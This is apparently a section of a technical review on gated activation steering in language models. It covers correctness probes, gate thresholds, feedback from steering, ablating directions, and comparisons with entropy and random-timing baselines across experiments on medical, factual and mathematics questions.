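Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and steering on every question corrects 10 wrong answers and makes 15 right ones wrong. A gate that fires on 40 questions at random loses 2 correct answers on average. A gate that fires on exactly the 40 wrong answers gains 10. But if steering corrects no wrong answers, even the perfect gate does no better than not steering.

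### Activations unlike the training data

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct the mistakes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions. A logistic probe learned to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the last token of each finished answer. During generation, the gate applied this probe at every token and steered when the probability of a correct answer looked low. The table gives the results on 300 questions:

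| Steering | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| No gate | 52.0 | −8.0 | 39 | 63 |
| Gate fires below a probability of 0.5 | 57.0 | −3.0 | 37 | 46 |
| Gate fires below 0.3 | 61.3 | +1.3 | 35 | 31 |
| Strength scaled by the probe | 62.7 | +2.7 | 45 | 37 |
| Fires below 0.5, pushes along the probe's direction | 60.3 | +0.3 | 38 | 37 |

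Steering without a gate significantly reduced accuracy, and gating brought it back to about the level without steering. None of the gated results differs significantly from no steering.

The probe gave more than 93% of tokens a probability below 0.5, although the model answered 60% of the questions correctly, so the first gate steered almost everything. Even the stricter threshold of 0.3 steered 61% of tokens. The activation can draw on the whole argument only at the last token. A boundary between two kinds of finished answer doesn't show where unfinished ones will fall. Similarly, in Herbster and colleagues' tests, the honesty probe's boundary didn't show where ordinary questions would fall.

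The experiment is small, so the best gate's gain of 2.7 points could be due to chance. The 95% interval, calculated from the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers, runs from about −3 to +9 points, so a useful gain also remains possible. When Liu removed ten random directions from the activations, one at a time, the changes in accuracy on 300 questions ranged from −2.0 to +3.3 points.

Correctness was also hard to detect. The gate's probe read layer 16. Even at layer 21, which Liu chose after comparing all 32 layers, a correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.716 on held-out answers sampled the same way as the training answers. On the test questions, its AUROC was 0.610. Liu attributes most of the drop to temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are and was 0.8 for the training answers but 0.1 in the test.

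A fixed direction has the same problem. Liu computed the mean difference between right and wrong answers at both temperatures. At the layers where detection worked best, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41. Matching the mix of error types or the number of examples changed the original direction very little (cosines above 0.98), so neither explains why the two directions differ.

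Changing the token position also matters. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a direction from the last token doesn't reflect the class averages and spread of earlier tokens. That would explain why their detectors did worse when they used the maximum score over all tokens.

A raw mean difference can even leave a gate stuck. In a side experiment, Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations towards a direction w, with a gate that depends on the cosine between w and the activation h:

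g = [0.15 − tanh(20·cos(h, w))] / 1.15

limited to values between 0 and 1. A cosine of −0.1 opens this gate to 0.97, and a cosine of +0.1 closes it completely, so a small offset shared by all texts can outweigh any difference between them. With the mean difference as w, the gate was fully open in Gemma on both the task texts and unrelated neutral sentences. For sentiment in Llama, it was closed on both. A direction that partly corrected for covariance did better there, with an average g of 0.32 on task texts and 0.03 on neutral ones.

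The obvious remedy is to fit the signal and set its threshold on the activations the gate will read in use, those of tokens in half-written answers sampled at the temperature used in practice. Liu tried only stricter thresholds and scaling, and Sadeghi and Becker did not compute directions from all token positions. But a mismatch doesn't always stop a gate from helping. DSAS reduced toxicity even though it fits its probe to sentence averages and applies it to tokens.

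### Steering changes later readings

A gate that turns steering on or off at each token affects its own later inputs. Steering one token changes that token's activations at later layers, and later tokens draw on those activations through attention. Steering can also change which word the model writes next, and so all the text that follows.

To see what this can do, suppose a hard gate fires when its score is above 0, and the score at each token is

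sₜ₊₁ = u + k·gₜ

where u is the score without steering and k is the effect of having steered the previous token. If u = 1 and k = −2, the scores run 1, −1, 1, −1, and the gate fires on every other token although all of them need steering. If u = −1 and k = 2, no token needs steering, but a single wrong firing raises the next score to 1 and the gate stays on for the rest of the answer.

If the gate scores an activation after the steering vector has been added, steering changes the score by α(w·v), where w is the probe direction, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. For vectors of a given length, this change is largest when w and v point in the same direction, and only 30% as large when their cosine is 0.3. Using the same mean difference for detection and steering therefore causes more feedback than detecting with a probe that points in a different direction.

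MERA and StMP stop steering once the score has moved far enough. This feedback is useful when the behaviour changes along with the score, but if only the score changes, the gate switches off too early.

There is little evidence on the size of these effects, and it is mixed. *VERS* steers a reasoning model at paragraph breaks to shorten its working. In one test, it processed 789 steered answers again with and without the steering, keeping the text the same. For 99.1% of later tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%, so little of the effect came through attention to the steered activations. Because the text was fixed, the test leaves out the effect of different wording, which must be substantial, since the same method shortened answers to school mathematics questions by 46%.

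*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The effect of steering lasted about 32 tokens.

Feedback probably doesn't explain the 93% in the medical study. The steering vector there pointed from wrong answers towards right ones, so earlier steering should, if anything, have raised the probe's estimates.

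If the probe reads a layer before the steered one, steering a token doesn't change the probe's reading of that same token. Deciding only once, from the prompt, whether to steer removes all feedback, but this works only if the condition is already detectable in the prompt. For the kind of error that Liu studied most closely, a probe on the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 54.4%, barely above chance, compared with 62.3% at the end of the answer. For conditions that develop during the answer, researchers could refit the probe on steered answers, since the gate will have to work on those. *VERS* lists a gate that works on steered text as an open problem.

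### A correct firing with an ineffective push

The same medical study examines this problem most closely. Liu defined overthinking as a long wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in at least 60% of attempts. These errors seem good targets for steering because the model usually answers these questions correctly.

Liu tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength on Llama, most of them on all 1,273 test questions. The combinations used mean differences, probe directions and vectors taken from the prompt, and some steered at several layers at once. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering with the direction from the probe that best separated overthinking from correct answers (81.5% accuracy) raised the model's accuracy by 1.5 points at one strength, which was not significant, and lowered it by 3.8 points at twice that strength. Steering with a refusal vector raised the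 number of refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to 9, which shows that the code itself worked.

One possible reason is that the overthinking vector is hard to separate from the rest of the model's reasoning. About 88% of its squared length lay along a direction shared with other kinds of mistake, and steering along that direction on every question lowered the score by 12.1 points. The refusal vector had almost no overlap with the shared direction. Liu suggests checking this overlap before steering, but acknowledges that a comparison of only two behaviours can't establish a cut-off.

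Timing may also contribute. In a separate test, steering only the first half of the answer lowered the score by 11.0 points, while steering either the second half or the whole answer lowered it by 7.0. The signal is clearest at the end of an answer, when little of the answer is left to steer.

Would a better detector have rescued the gate? In the 300-question test, ungated steering corrected 39 of 120 wrong answers and spoiled 63 of 180 right ones. Suppose a gate scores each finished answer and has the model write it again with steering if the score suggests an error. Its expected net gain in correct answers is

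39 × TPR − 63 × FPR

With the equal-spread normal model and the best threshold for each detector, this gives:

| AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 15% | 8% | 0.3 |
| 0.716 | 42% | 16% | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 83% | 9% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 13.0 |

Even the best threshold therefore gains almost nothing at the AUROC the layer-21 probe reached on the test questions. The table is also based on the assumption that steering helps flagged wrong answers as often as unflagged ones. Liu found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on individual questions. A gate based on that confidence should do about as well as random firing, by the equation at the start of the section.

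The large gains in the last two rows don't mean that the vector corrects the model's reasoning, because a wrong multiple-choice answer that changes will sometimes become the right one by luck, and a perfect detector would keep every lucky change. Asking again could give a similar benefit. Without steering, taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy on the full test by 7.4 points.

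Kirin also found correctness easier to read than to change, in this case on logic puzzles. The experiments tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction:

- the weights of a probe;
- the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers;
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction;
- the gradient of a probe's score;
- three small trained networks, each with a different training target.

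Steering changed the outputs but didn't consistently improve success on held-out questions. One of the trained networks increased its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The steering directions also came from older probes, not the one that predicted correctness early in the answer, so the tests don't show what steering along that probe would do.

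Replacing the gate's trained probe with a fixed direction can't solve this problem, because the steering vector causes it. A different kind of intervention might solve it. Liu trained a small nonlinear network on the same right and wrong answers to compute a separate change for each activation. The network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025).

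The other remedy is to use a probe's score without steering. When the medical model answered only the 60% of questions on which the layer-21 probe was most confident, its accuracy was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on all questions. Using a probe to choose among ten finished answers gained 5.3 points. In Kirin's logic task, keeping the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when the ranking used only features such as length and the model's confidence in its words.

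### A probe that reads a correlate

A probe can predict a condition by detecting something that usually accompanies it. Kirin's probe used the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion to predict whether they would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens predicted this with an AUROC of only 0.515.

Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so a probe could score well by detecting difficulty. Kirin checked this on 1,164 new questions with a baseline that combined those word probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it required. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining the baseline and the probe gave 0.734, but the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A gate that responds to difficulty would steer both right and wrong answers to the same hard question.

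Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so its score reflects more than difficulty. It also seems to reflect how early an answer reaches its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78%. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs in that group correctly, but only 52% of the others. If a probe mostly detects early conclusions, steering against its score might slow the model down without making it right more often.

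The labels can also reflect a correlate of correctness, such as solution length. In an earlier test on school mathematics, Kirin limited answers to 224 tokens, and 60.6% were marked correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers with a readable result were correct. Many of the answers originally marked wrong had reached the token limit before finishing, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to recognise long solutions.

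A probe that detects a correlate of its target often fails when the setting changes, which may be why Bajwa and Poesio's last-token deception probe did poorly on new kinds of examples. Kirin's probes could rank finished answers by quality, but their AUROC for predicting which of the model's own answers were right was 0.35 to 0.48, at or below chance. That test used only 16 questions.

A mean difference can have the same fault. It may lose less accuracy on new examples, but it includes every consistent difference between the two classes, even a feature that only happens to correlate with the class throughout the training data.

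Researchers can look for correlates by holding out whole conditions instead of random examples, comparing answers to the same question, or giving a classifier only the text. In Kirin's second set, a simple word-based classifier ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe, so a gate on that set would gain little from reading activations.

A further check is to remove the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If d is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

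h′ = h − (d·h)d

For h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), d·h is 2, and subtracting 2d from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6). This makes the score along d zero and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. If the model then behaves exactly as before, it probably makes little use of that direction, and the probe may be detecting a by-product.

When Liu removed the mean-difference direction for overthinking at layer 16, accuracy on the full test fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), whereas removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The model therefore uses something along this direction. It may be a representation of overthinking, or it may be information the model needs to answer correctly, and Liu considers both explanations equally consistent with the data. A drop in accuracy is therefore only weak support for a gate that uses the direction, though the absence of a drop would be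 a stronger warning against it.

Removing a direction doesn't necessarily stop detection either. Liu removed three mean-difference directions computed on one half of the data, and a classifier's accuracy on the other half fell by only 0.2 points. Other directions carried much the same information, so a probe can detect a condition along a direction that plays little part in producing the model's answer.

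### Simpler signals and random timing

Even when a gate helps, a method that takes fewer resources may help as much. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They steered three models towards saying "I don't know". Their targets were uncertain errors, where the model's main answer was wrong, none of five further samples was right, and at most two of the five repeated the main answer.

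The probe gate read the last token of the prompt. A second gate used the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Both gates used the 90th-percentile threshold described earlier. A third method steered every question, but more weakly, at a strength chosen to lose as many correct answers as the probe gate did.

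The table gives the rise in "I don't know" answers in percentage points. The rise should be high for uncertain errors and low for correct answers.

| Model | Questions | Ungated | Probe gate | Entropy gate | Weaker, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uncertain errors | 44.4 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Uncertain errors | 30.1 | 25.2 | 22.8 | 12.2 |
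| Qwen3.5 9B | Correct answers | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Uncertain errors | 18.3 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Correct answers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The probe gate did better than weaker steering in all three models, but the margin varied widely. In Qwen, the gate produced twice the gain of weaker steering for the same amount of harm. In Llama, its advantage was 4 points, or about 7 of the 180 uncertain errors, so weaker steering alone achieved most of the benefit.

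Neither gate was better in every model. Sadeghi and Becker's rule requires a gate to keep at least 80% of the gain from ungated steering while losing at most half as many correct answers. The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate passed only in Llama. The Gemma results can't show which gate is better, because ungated steering lost only 5 of Gemma's 644 correct answers and each gate lost 4.

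The two gates' costs differ slightly in the table, but results at other thresholds allow a fairer comparison. In Llama, the entropy gate kept 90% of the gain at 46% of the cost, and the probe gate would have kept about 73% at the same cost. In Qwen, at 43% of the cost, the probe gate kept 92% of the gain and the entropy gate kept 76%.

Entropy is a natural alternative signal here because the targets are answers the model is unsure about. These answers are also easy to change. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised the rate of "I don't know" answers on uncertain errors by 7 points in Llama and 9 in Qwen, but only 1 in Gemma.

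The probe in this experiment was already a fixed direction, a discriminant that Sadeghi and Becker computed by formula. They didn't test a plain mean difference or a logistic probe as the gating signal, so their results don't show which of those two would work better. The results do show that either would need to beat entropy, which requires no direction.

Random choice can also be a hard baseline to beat. Kirin used a probe to decide which questions should get more passes through the looped model's layers. A second pass raised the share of questions solved from 38% to 84%. But at all 19 computing budgets, the probe's choices failed to beat the top 5% of random assignments with the same mix of passes. With only 50 held-out questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit. It involved no steering, but a gate also needs a test that separates the benefit of an intervention from the benefit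 of choosing where to apply it.

*VERS* makes the same separation for steering. Its vector makes the model recheck its work less often, which saves tokens but lowers accuracy somewhat on hard problems, possibly because a few of the suppressed checks would have caught an error. At each paragraph break, a logistic probe predicted whether a check that would catch an error was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. When the probe predicted one, the gate suspended steering at that break and the next three. The control suspended steering equally often, but at random.

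On 400 hard mathematics questions with four answers each, the probe gate did not measurably improve accuracy over the control (1.0 point lower, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6). It also saved about a third fewer tokens, 20.1% compared with 29.5%.

The gate probably failed to help partly because useful checks are rare. The unsteered model corrected a wrong answer in only 1.8% of the episodes in which it doubted itself. Most of the gate's alarms were therefore probably false, and each one suspended steering at four paragraph breaks in a row. Useful checks would be just as rare for a gate that used a fixed direction, so it would need to detect them much more accurately to do better.

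Building selectivity into the steering vector didn't work either. A vector made only from moments of unnecessary doubt was almost identical to one made from useful doubt, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. *VERS* instead proposes better labels for the probe, which would also count a check as useful if it works through a necessary case, even if it doesn't change the answer.
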